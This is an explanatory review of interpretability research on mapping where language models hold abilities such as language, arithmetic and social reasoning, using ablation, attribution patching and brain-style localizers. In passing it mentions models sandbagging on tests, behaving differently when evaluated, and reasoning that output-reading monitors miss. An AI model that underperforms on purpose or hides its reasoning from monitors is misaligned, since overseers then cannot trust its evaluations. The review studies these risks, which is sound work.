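# Locating Abilities Inside Language Models: Functional Maps and What They Add to Behavioural Tests

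## What it means to locate an ability inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that calculates which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next in a text. Models trained on this one task can write working code, add numbers, infer what a character in a story feels and find security holes in software. These abilities come from training, a process that developers design and that sets billions of numbers called weights. Nobody writes the abilities into the network or plans what any single weight will do.

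Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), sets a practical standard: someone understands a network if knowing its mechanisms helps them predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal with it.

One branch of the field studies where abilities are located inside a model. Researchers choose a task, look for the internal components that matter to it, disable them and record what the model loses. The result is a functional map, which assigns abilities or functions to components. Neurologists have long reasoned in a similar way from patients with brain injuries. Nearly all the maps so far come from open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) with at most about 123 billion weights.

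### The parts that researchers can map

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It represents each token in the text as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer uses the lists to compute new values, which it adds to them. The running total is called the residual stream.

Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, they can carry whether a subject is singular or plural to a verb later in the sentence. A model with 32 heads in each of its 32 layers has 1,024 heads. The MLP works on one position at a time, and each of its hidden units is called an MLP neuron. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the product to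 the residual stream. A component's activation is the value it takes on a given input, whereas the weights are fixed after training. Researchers can also map the weights themselves, which are the smallest parts available.

Although neurons look like the natural unit of analysis, most researchers avoided them for years because many seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many of them. Researchers therefore began to train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, tends to stand for one concept. But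 this process loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

In 2026 several groups returned to neurons as the unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) in one open model have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they write to the output, and found that a neuron contributes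 two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

It is less settled how many neurons a model needs for each token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So a neuron is probably a usable unit, but how many neurons a whole ability uses is a separate question, and the number may well grow with model size.

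### Reading, estimating and disabling

The least invasive operation is to read activations, the values a model computes as it processes text. Researchers record them over many texts and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict some property of the text from them, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and Sharkey and colleagues list this gap between correlation and cause among the method's open problems.

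To find out what the model uses, researchers change something and watch the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, work with minimal pairs, two nearly identical problems with different right answers: 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, say. In principle one could take each neuron in turn, give it the value it has on the second problem while the model works on the first, and see how far the answer shifts from 101 towards 102. That takes a separate run for every neuron, and large models have far too many. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate:

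importance ≈ (activation on the alternative problem − activation on the original) × slope

The slope, or gradient, is the rate at which the model's preference for 101 over 102 changes as that neuron's activation changes. Suppose a neuron has the value 2.0 on the original problem and 0.5 on the alternative, and each extra unit raises the preference for 101 by 0.4. Swapping in the alternative value should then change the preference for 101, the right answer, by (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all neurons. The method treats a curved relation as a straight line, which Sharkey and colleagues call a sometimes poor approximation, so it is best used to produce a shortlist of neurons.

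Ablation tests the shortlist by disabling the components on it. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a head's output to zero and define its importance for a task as the resulting drop in the model's accuracy. Setting an output to zero can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, so other researchers insert the component's average value or its value on an alternative input. Han and colleagues mainly used values from an alternative input and got similar results with zeros and averages, which makes it less likely that their findings are due to the choice of replacement value.

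The number can also be negative. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) searches for small sets of heads whose removal improves a model's score on a task. It uses one set of examples to choose the heads and another to measure the gain. This precaution matters just as much when searching for heads whose removal lowers the score. A model with 1,024 heads has more than nine trillion subsets of five, and some of them will look important on any given hundred questions by luck.

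Removing any part of a language model tends to make it worse, so a drop in performance does not by itself show that the removed part supports a particular ability. A matched control helps test this by ablating equally many, similar components outside the supposed module. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), random lesions also lowered the models' language scores, and larger ones lowered them more. The evidence for the located parts was that targeted lesions of the same size did more harm. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) also includes a random ablation, to separate the effect of removing particular weights from the effect of removing any weights at all.

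Disturbing random units as a control can overturn a result. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) disturbed units in a model until its naming errors resembled those of people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. Random subsets of units reproduced the patients' overall pattern just as well as a same-sized set chosen by a localisation method. Testing only the chosen units would have wrongly suggested that the effect depended on which units were disturbed.

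Controls also vary in strictness. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the top-ranked heads hurt performance far more than removing the same number of heads with importance scores near zero. This confirms that the ranking works, but the control is weak because the researchers chose heads that mattered little. Random heads from the same layers, about as active as the targets, would be a stricter control.

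### When damage counts as evidence of a module

A functional module is a set of components that matters much more for one kind of task than for others. Selectivity measures this difference by comparing the harm that ablating the module does to the target task with the harm it does to other tasks. An invented example has two candidate modules, A and B, and two tasks on which the intact model scores 80%.

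| Components removed | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Module A | 40% | 78% |
| Module B | 79% | 50% |
| Equally many others | 79% | 79% |

Removing module A lowers the score on task 1 by 40 points and on task 2 by 2. Removing module B lowers the score on task 1 by 1 point and on task 2 by 30. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Module A is more selective if we measure selectivity by the difference between the two drops (38 points against 29), but B is more selective if we use their ratio (30 to 1 against 20 to 1). A ratio can be very large merely because the harm to other tasks is close to zero, so it helps to report the raw drops as well.

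Either half of the pattern alone is much weaker evidence than both together. If we knew only that removing A ruins task 1 and spares task 2, task 1 might simply be more fragile than task 2. Finding that removing B ruins task 2 and spares task 1 rules that out. Researchers don't always find both halves. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) describes a network that repeats real and invented words. A theory from cognitive science assigns these two kinds of words to separate routes. The paper reports ablating each hidden unit in turn, and the results suggested only a single dissociation between the routes.

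Even when a map shows different components mattering most for two tasks, one task can depend on both sets. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, the heads critical for naming an object overlapped little with those critical for finding it in a picture, yet removing the naming heads still badly damaged the model's ability to find objects.

A part of a model is necessary for an ability if the ability fails without it, and sufficient if the ability survives with that part alone. Necessity is easier to show, but it can mislead, because any part the model needs to process the question is necessary for every answer. To distinguish such parts from more specialised ones, *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses three labels in its analysis of twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model. It calls a unit universal if it ranks among the most important in a majority of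 tasks, family-shared if its importance concentrates in one family of related tasks, and task-specific if only one task requires it.

Sufficiency fails more often. Bair and colleagues found small sets of heads that their models needed for particular abilities, but in preliminary experiments the models performed quite poorly when most of the other heads were disabled. The abilities therefore also depend on other parts of the network. Researchers who want the complete machinery for a task look for a circuit, a subnetwork judged on faithfulness (whether it behaves like the full model), completeness (whether it includes everything important) and minimality (whether it contains no useless parts). Necessity is also hard to test, because networks often contain backup components that take over when the main ones fail. An ablation that has no effect is therefore poor evidence that the model wasn't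 using the ablated part.

A model has an ability if it can do the task under some reasonable way of prompting, equipping or briefly training it, whether or not it does so by default. A drop in score after an ablation shows directly only that the model has stopped doing something under one set of prompts. The model may still have the ability. For example, Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and most of them appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

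### What tests of behaviour establish

A behavioural test judges a model only by its outputs, and a benchmark is a fixed, scored set of such tests. These tests are the best way to show that an ability exists, because a model that solves hard problems it has never seen can solve hard problems, however it works internally.

Failure is harder to interpret, because scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to get a model's best performance. In a call for research proposals that closed in 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described capability evaluations as closer to snapshots of current performance than guides to future development. It noted that nobody could yet predict well how much later enhancements would raise a score. It also raised the questions of whether a test measures the ability it is named after (construct validity) and whether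 a model is underperforming on purpose (sandbagging).

Even a sound test covers only some of the inputs a model may encounter. Adding more tests often helps, but a score still doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point out that two models can behave identically while one reasons soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. Their main case is a standard task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On popular datasets, models could often give the right label after seeing only *one* of the two sentences, so a good score no longer showed that a model had compared them. Later work found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use this shortcut, so the benchmark score was compatible with either method.

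### Four claims for looking inside

In their review, Sharkey and colleagues make the broadest case for internal maps, which they hope will do four things that behavioural tests do badly.

One reason to locate abilities inside a model is to reveal those that tests miss, either because the testers never drew them out or because the model held back. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, makes a related argument for Anthropic's interpretability team, which has moved from explaining whole networks towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. More capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only outputs and written reasoning may catch less. Lindsey is more concerned with unwanted behaviour than hidden ability, but both arguments assume that the activations contain information missing from the text.

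Maps might also predict behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from those used to build or check a test. Lee and colleagues want interpretability to do this, and they explain why it is hard. Suppose a translation model's training data contain only male doctors and no other men, and a neuron fires for every one of them. The training data can't show whether the neuron detects doctors or men, but the two readings give opposite predictions for the first female doctor. A map built from a finite set of inputs has the same problem with new inputs as a benchmark does, unless it describes the right mechanism.

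There is less evidence that we can anticipate abilities that arise in training. The best-known example involves the induction head, an attention mechanism that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which these heads appeared as a model became able to learn from examples in its prompt, but this is a correlation for one simple mechanism. They also cite evidence that finetuning, a short round of further training, mostly strengthens circuits that already exist. If that holds generally, a map of a current model would give some indication of what a little more training could bring out.

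Finally, a map should show which parts to edit, remove or retrain to change one ability without affecting the others. On this basis, Bair and colleagues claim that their work has implications for model editing and safety. They also cite the main reason for doubt, a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that editing the weights where a fact seems to be stored is not always the best way to change that fact. A part whose removal breaks an ability may not be the best place to change it.

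Lee and colleagues ask for claims that experiments could refute, that hold up across repeated runs, and that have predictive power. They grade four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and find that none meets all three standards. Ablation maps are not among the four, but the same standards apply to them.

### Added information

Whether an internal map is worth having alongside a benchmark is a question with a precise form. Let B be a model's benchmark scores, M what the map shows about the model, and Y some later behaviour that matters. The added information is the improvement in predicting Y from M when B is already known. In the notation of information theory:

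I(Y;M|B) = H(Y|B) − H(Y|M,B)

Here H(Y|B) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once B is known, and H(Y|M,B) is the uncertainty that remains once the map M is also known. The map adds information about Y if H(Y|M,B) is less than H(Y|B).

Suppose twenty models all score 70% on a benchmark, but ten solve the problems by one mechanism and score 65% on a new kind of input, while the other ten use another mechanism and score 35%. An evaluator who has only the benchmark can't tell the models apart, so they predict the average of 50% for each and are wrong by 15 points every time. With a map that distinguishes the mechanisms, and a few earlier models to show which result goes with each, the evaluator can predict all twenty scores correctly. The map adds one bit of information per model because it identifies which of two outcomes to expect when the benchmark score alone makes them equally likely.

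Real maps contain errors. If this one puts two models from each group of ten in the wrong group, the average result is 59% in one labelled group and 41% in the other. Predictions based on those averages are off by 9.6 points on average, and the added information falls to about 0.28 bits, nearly three quarters less than an error-free map would provide. Small samples can also make a map look more accurate than it is. A map detailed enough to give each of the twenty models its own label would fit every result but could not predict the result for a new model. The test therefore has to use models that played no part in building the predictor.

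A map can be correct and still add nothing to behavioural tests. If all twenty models had used the same mechanism, M would be the same for each of them and I(Y;M|B) would be zero, however clean the ablation results were. Well-controlled ablations show that certain parts carry an ability, but a map adds information only if models, or inputs, differ in those parts in ways that help predict Y once B is known. Researchers can also test for added information within a single model, by checking whether its activations help predict which of its answers will be wrong, beyond what its outputs already predict.

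The result also depends on what goes into B. In the example, an evaluator could have tested each model on fifty of the new inputs and told the two groups apart fairly reliably without looking inside any model. If B included those scores, the map would add almost nothing. A fair comparison therefore sets the map against the best behavioural tests that the same effort could produce. Maps can help most when no such test is available, either because the new inputs don't exist yet or because the model behaves differently when someone is testing it.

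## Language and three kinds of reasoning mapped with methods from brain research

Neuroscientists have found networks in the human brain that specialise in different kinds of thinking. The language network, mostly in the left hemisphere, responds strongly to sentences and only weakly to arithmetic or music. People with damage to this network alone can lose much of their language and still do sums, reason and work out what others believe. Arithmetic, logic and other demanding problems engage the multiple demand network. Stories about other people's thoughts engage the theory of mind network, and a further network responds to questions about how objects move and fall. Some neuroscientists dispute parts of this scheme, but researchers can use it as a list of functions to look for in a language model.

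Brain research also provides a method for locating abilities. To find the language network in a particular person, researchers scan the brain while the person reads sentences, and again while the person reads lists of non-words such as "pront" and "blay". Both tasks involve looking at letters, so regions that respond more to the sentences probably do something specific to language. Researchers call this kind of comparison a functional localizer.

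### Language units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same localizer on 18 language models, ten in each experiment and none with more than 13 billion weights. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, then ranked its units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences. A unit here is one number in the residual stream as it leaves a layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. They called the top 1% the model's "language units".

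The researchers then set these units to zero. Intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and most still did after losing a random 1% of their units. Without its language units, Mistral-7B instead wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

They also built localizers for two other brain networks, one for demanding problems and one for theory of mind. For the first, they compared the models' activations on hard and easy sums, then tested the models on multiple-choice mathematics questions. For the second, they compared ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph or map. Both kinds describe a mismatch with reality, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind. They then tested the models on short stories in which a character moves an object, sometimes while another character is away. The table averages the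 results over ten models.

| Units located | Tested on | Intact score | Located 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Three language benchmarks | 73.3% | 44.8% | 70.9% |
| Demanding problems | Mathematics (guessing gives 25%) | 37.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| Theory of mind | Object stories (guessing gives 50%) | 64.9% | 60.0% | 60.1% |

The effect for language is large and appears in all ten models. For the other two, the average effect is close to zero, though a few models fit the prediction. Phi-3.5-Mini's mathematics score fell from 40.3% to 32.1% when it lost the located units and did not drop when it lost random ones. Qwen2.5-3B lost about nine points either way. On the false-belief stories, it did far worse without random units (46.9%) than without its theory of mind units (77.1%).

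The tests may explain some of this. Several models scored little better than guessing while intact, so damaging them could hardly lower their scores. Twenty stories is also very little material for finding a module. AlKhamissi and colleagues also note that they used only one benchmark for each kind of reasoning, and that larger models might be more specialised.

Outlier units might explain the language result. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a few units in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Even storing these outliers imprecisely ruins a model. If the localizer tends to select them, setting them to zero would wreck the model's language whether or not they are specific to language, and random samples would mostly miss them. The ranking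 offers some protection because its t-test divides each unit's difference by its normal variation, so large activations alone shouldn't put a unit at the top. But a few outliers among a thousand units might be enough to do the damage. A better control would remove random units with equally large activations.

Some independent evidence links the units to language. They responded more to natural language than to equations, C++ code or random characters, and their responses to scrambled sentences and grammatical nonsense resembled those of the brain's language network. The study didn't find a dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it can't do any task posed in words. By contrast, a person with damage to the language network can often still reason, at least when a task doesn't depend on words.

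### Grammar against reasoning

Hanna and colleagues looked directly for a dissociation between formal linguistic ability, which is getting the form of language right, and functional ability, which is using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story. They chose five tasks of each type. In a formal task, a model might have to supply the verb after "The keys on the cabinet", and in a functional one, it might have to name the object in Box F after reading a description of several boxes.

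For each task they searched for a circuit, in this case a set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that can do the task more or less alone. To test a circuit, they ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but gave every connection outside the circuit the value it has on "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are" to "is", the circuit is enough. They scored this as faithfulness:

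F = (m_circuit − m_altered) / (m_full − m_altered)

Here m is the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular one. Suppose the intact model scores 0.8 on the original sentence and −0.8 on the altered one, and the circuit scores 0.56. Then F = (0.56 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.85. For each task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reached 0.85. In their five models, which had 2 to 8 billion weights, these circuits contained about 1% to 3% of all connections.

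The circuits for different formal tasks shared few connections, though they should share many if grammar had a module of its own. The median overlap, measured as the connections found in both circuits divided by those found in either, was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have about 26 in common in the first case and 20 in the second. Much of what all the circuits shared was a "backbone" of MLP blocks running through every layer.

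Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the *other* tasks and calculated its faithfulness there, which gave a different answer from overlap. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 when the circuit and the task were of different types. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group. Overlap counts every connection equally, whereas faithfulness gives more weight to those that affect performance more, so faithfulness is probably the better guide to whether two tasks use the same mechanism. It still doesn't show much of a module, because a circuit that recovers 11% of the performance on another grammar task mostly fails at it.

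These analyses treat an MLP block as one component, although it contains tens of thousands of neurons. Two tasks might use the same block but entirely different neurons inside it.

### Scoring neurons on an addition problem

Han and colleagues at MIT mapped these individual neurons. One model they studied, Qwen2.5-32B, has 64 layers with 27,648 MLP neurons in each, or about 1.8 million in total. Activation patching, which swaps each neuron's value directly, would take far too long because it needs one run for each component on each example (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). A thousand addition problems would take 1.8 billion runs.

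Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per problem. Han and colleagues subtract the activations in the opposite order from the earlier formula, so that neurons supporting the right answer get positive scores:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × slope

Here are four invented neurons for the pair 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Neuron A is from the earlier example, and the slope is again the rate at which the preference for 101 over 102 changes with the neuron's activation.

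| Neuron | Activation on 86 + 15 | Activation on 86 + 16 | Slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Neuron A's activation changes when 15 becomes 16, and that change affects the answer. Neuron B's activation changes even more, but nothing later in the network uses its signal to choose between the answers. Neuron D makes the wrong answer more likely. Neuron C scores zero because its activation is the same for both problems, even though the answer depends heavily on it. It might help the model identify the problem as a sum. The method finds neurons that affect the answer by responding to the difference between the two problems, but it misses those that matter equally for both.

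The method's straight-line estimates are also fairly rough. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and real effects for the connections in a very small model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large. The worst errors occurred where the real effect levelled off on the way to the alternative value. The method still recovered known circuits better than alternatives that need more computation, perhaps because finding a circuit requires only a decent ranking of connections. Han and colleagues also use the method for ranking. They add up each neuron's scores over all the problems in a task and keep the top 0.1%, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

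### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues applied this method to six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, from four families. They used 46 tasks and assigned each to one of the four brain networks:

- **Language (8 tasks).** For example, "The actresses" needs "stand" and "The actress" needs "stands".
- **Formal reasoning (20 tasks).** These cover arithmetic, logic and short computer programs.
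- **Physical reasoning (9 tasks).** A hollow rubber duck floats in the bath and an iron chain sinks in the pool.
- **Social reasoning (9 tasks).** Ali feels joyful after winning a competition and sad after losing it.

Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9% between their top neurons, against 3.0% for tasks from different domains. If each task has 2,000 top neurons, that corresponds to about 457 shared neurons for tasks from the same domain and 117 for tasks from different domains. Two random sets of that size would share about two neurons, so the modules are only partly separate, even across domains.

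The researchers also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps, and compared these groups with the four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.78. This shows that the brain-based division fits well, but it can't show that four is the natural number of groups, because the algorithm had to produce four. Other researchers have dropped preset domains.

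The researchers then ablated the neurons identified for one task while testing the model on another. To test the effect of arithmetic neurons on a code task, for example, they ran the model on a code problem but gave those neurons the values they would have had on the altered version of that problem. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The cross-domain ablations are good controls because they remove the same number of neurons, and those neurons are also important for some task.

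| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Own neurons, own tasks | Own neurons, other tasks | Other neurons, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | −20.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | −32.0 | −3.0 | −1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | −16.0 | −4.1 | −4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | −7.9 | −2.0 | −3.7 |

The last three columns give changes in accuracy in percentage points. Language and formal reasoning form a convincing double dissociation, because each domain's neurons matter a lot for its own tasks and very little for others. Physical reasoning is less selective. The evidence for a social module is the weakest, because the difference between domains was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

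The overall figure of 25.9 points does not show this variation. It is weighted towards formal reasoning, which has the largest losses and, with 20 tasks, supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If the four domains count equally, the average within-domain loss is 19.1 points.

One theory of why brains have modules is that specialised neurons save energy, since only a few need to be active at a time. Han and colleagues conclude that this can't be the only reason, because a language model developed modules under no such energy constraint. They suggest that modules also stop different computations from interfering with each other, both while the system works and while it learns, but they didn't test this. They compare the result to unrelated species evolving the same trait, as bats and whales did with echolocation. Language models and brains are less independent than that, because the models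 learned from text that people wrote.

### How much the located neurons matter

Swapping in values from an altered problem disables a neuron and also gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also tried setting the same neurons to zero or to their average values, which removes the original evidence without adding evidence for a wrong answer. This caused much smaller losses. For formal reasoning, the within-domain loss fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. For social reasoning, it fell from 5.6 to 1.9 and 1.5. Losses were still larger within domains than across them, so the modular pattern remained. But the model can evidently do most of these tasks fairly well without its top neurons, so these neurons are informative about the answer but only mildly necessary for producing it.

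The pattern also weakens as more neurons are included. Among the top 0.1% of neurons, overlap within domains is 4.3 times the overlap across them, but among the top 5% it is only 1.4 times (14.1% against 10.2%). Ablating the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43 points within a domain and almost 17 points outside it. There seem to be few specialised neurons and many more that the domains share.

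That probably accounts for some of the disagreement with Hanna and colleagues. They repeated their analysis with finer units, the individual numbers that heads and MLP blocks output, and again found no special overlap among grammar tasks. But each of their circuits had to do its task almost alone, so it had to include much of what Han and colleagues left out. Hanna and colleagues also used smaller models. However, when they tested which circuits could perform which tasks, the finer units separated formal from functional tasks more clearly than the connections had.

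The same reasoning helps explain why removing language units severely impaired models in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study, while Han and colleagues could disturb "language neurons" with almost no effect on reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which can pick out anything involved in processing text. Han and colleagues compared phrases such as "The actress" and "The actresses", which picks out neurons that carry grammatical number, and a model can add 86 and 15 without those. So the loss of 0.5 points in the table doesn't mean a model could reason with its whole language system switched off.

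Han and colleagues also tried a more drastic version, but on only one open-ended question, about how rubber bands age in a hot car. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. Removing the physical reasoning neurons instead left the grammar good but made the physics wrong.

### Ruling out the questions themselves

Perhaps the map only sorts questions by topic, since tasks in the same domain resemble each other. Social questions mention people and feelings, and physical ones mention objects and materials.

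As one of two tests of this, Han and colleagues ran the same procedure on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights that represents the meanings of such words but can't do most of the tasks. They counted a pair of problems as solved only if the model got both versions right, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. GPT-2 solved 77% of the pairs in language but only 3% in formal, 5% in physical and 9% in social reasoning, because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

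This shows that the questions alone don't produce the map in every model. It is weaker evidence that the map depends on ability, because GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. A fairer comparison would test one large model at several points in training, before and after it learned the tasks.

The second test compared the neurons with the wording of the tasks' questions. The researchers measured how similar the questions were in four ways, from counting shared words to using a network trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. They sorted the tasks into four groups on each measure. The best of the four reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the 0.78 they got from neurons. Being in the same domain still predicted higher neuron overlap after they adjusted for each type of similarity. The effect was much smaller after adjusting for sentence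 meaning (a standardised coefficient of 0.14) than for the other three (0.38 to 0.47), so shared meaning probably explains a good part of the pattern but not all of it.

These measures cover the questions but not the answers. Most arithmetic tasks and several of the code tasks end in a number, and Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last position before the answer. Some of the neurons that arithmetic and code share may therefore help to choose between numbers, regardless of the preceding calculation. Question layout might also contribute to the weaker separation of the physical and social domains, since seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social tasks first show the model two solved examples. Giving the same problems in different layouts and asking for different kinds of answer could test these possibilities.

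### Whether single neurons are the right thing to count

An older objection to any map made of neurons is that each neuron may mix unrelated concepts, as the theory of superposition predicts. If so, a list of neurons may not correspond to any particular function.

Mixing tends to hide modules in a map of broad domains, and it is hard to see how it could create the ones that Han and colleagues found. A neuron that helped with both verb endings and floating ducks would appear on the lists for both tasks, which would raise the overlap between domains, and ablating it would impair both. Mixing is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to say what a particular neuron does, or to remove an ability without side effects on tasks outside the 46.

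Researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued in late 2026 that there is much less mixing than most of the field believed. Cammarata, who helped to find the image-model neuron that fires for both cats and cars, now thinks the standard reading of such cases was wrong. The new explanation is that this neuron detects a V shape shared by cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In language models, Cammarata thinks most apparent mixing comes from neurons that begin to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Besides the roughly 90% of neuron poles with one main job, Cammarata estimates that 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

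Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as a single job. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, provide firmer evidence, because they tested whether descriptions of neurons could be used to make correct predictions. AI agents studied neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, another model could tell a passage that made the neuron fire from a random one with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, it predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and substituting those predictions for the real values undid 73% of the damage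 that could be undone after an ablation. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had most of the effect on the model. Some neurons responded to a mix of unrelated things.

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, explain how a neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs can still do one thing. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John" to the output, since the tool is called John the Ripper. They also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after researchers change many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

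So the evidence favours neurons as a unit for this kind of map, particularly because attribution patching tends to select neurons with large changes in activation, and researchers can describe strong activations best. But even a fact is spread over many neurons. An ability as broad as physical reasoning presumably involves far more, and nobody has checked what each of the thousands of neurons on Han and colleagues' lists does. Locating the top neurons for a domain is much easier than working out how they produce an answer together.

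### Questions that the model can already answer

Han and colleagues kept only the problems on which a model got both versions right, and included a task for a given model only if the model did so at least 60% of the time. This rule is sensible, because there is little point in looking for the neurons behind a correct answer when the model doesn't give one. But because the model must first pass a behavioural test, the map can show which neurons an ability relies on but can't reveal an ability that the test missed.

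It also isn't clear that such a map reveals much about how models differ. The six models had very similar patterns of overlap, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between pairs, where 1 is a perfect match. That is good evidence that the result is general, but a pattern that all capable models share adds no information to their benchmark scores. The remaining differences might be useful or might be noise. Han and colleagues didn't test whether they predict anything.

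The map is also coarse about code. Han and colleagues group code with arithmetic and logic because brain scans show that people reading programs mainly use the multiple demand network. The figures for formal reasoning average over all three, and if removing an arithmetic neuron harms performance on a code task, that counts as evidence for the formal reasoning module. These averages therefore can't show whether a model has neurons specific to code.

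The models also didn't have to write a program in any of the tasks. In five of them, the model sees a few lines of Python and has to give the output. One program multiplies 4 by 4 and adds 3, giving 19, and the altered version multiplies by 3 instead of adding it, giving 48. A model can answer by following the steps one at a time, as it would in a sum, so it's not very surprising that these tasks share neurons with arithmetic. Writing a program requires choosing the steps, and finding the parts of a model that do this requires tasks in which it writes code.

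## Attention heads that mathematics and code writing depend on

Bair and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had models write programs, and they mapped attention heads instead of neurons. They studied three Llama and three Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights and 512 to 1,920 heads. They found that disabling only five heads can lower a model's score on mathematics problems by up to 60 percentage points while barely changing its scores on general benchmarks.

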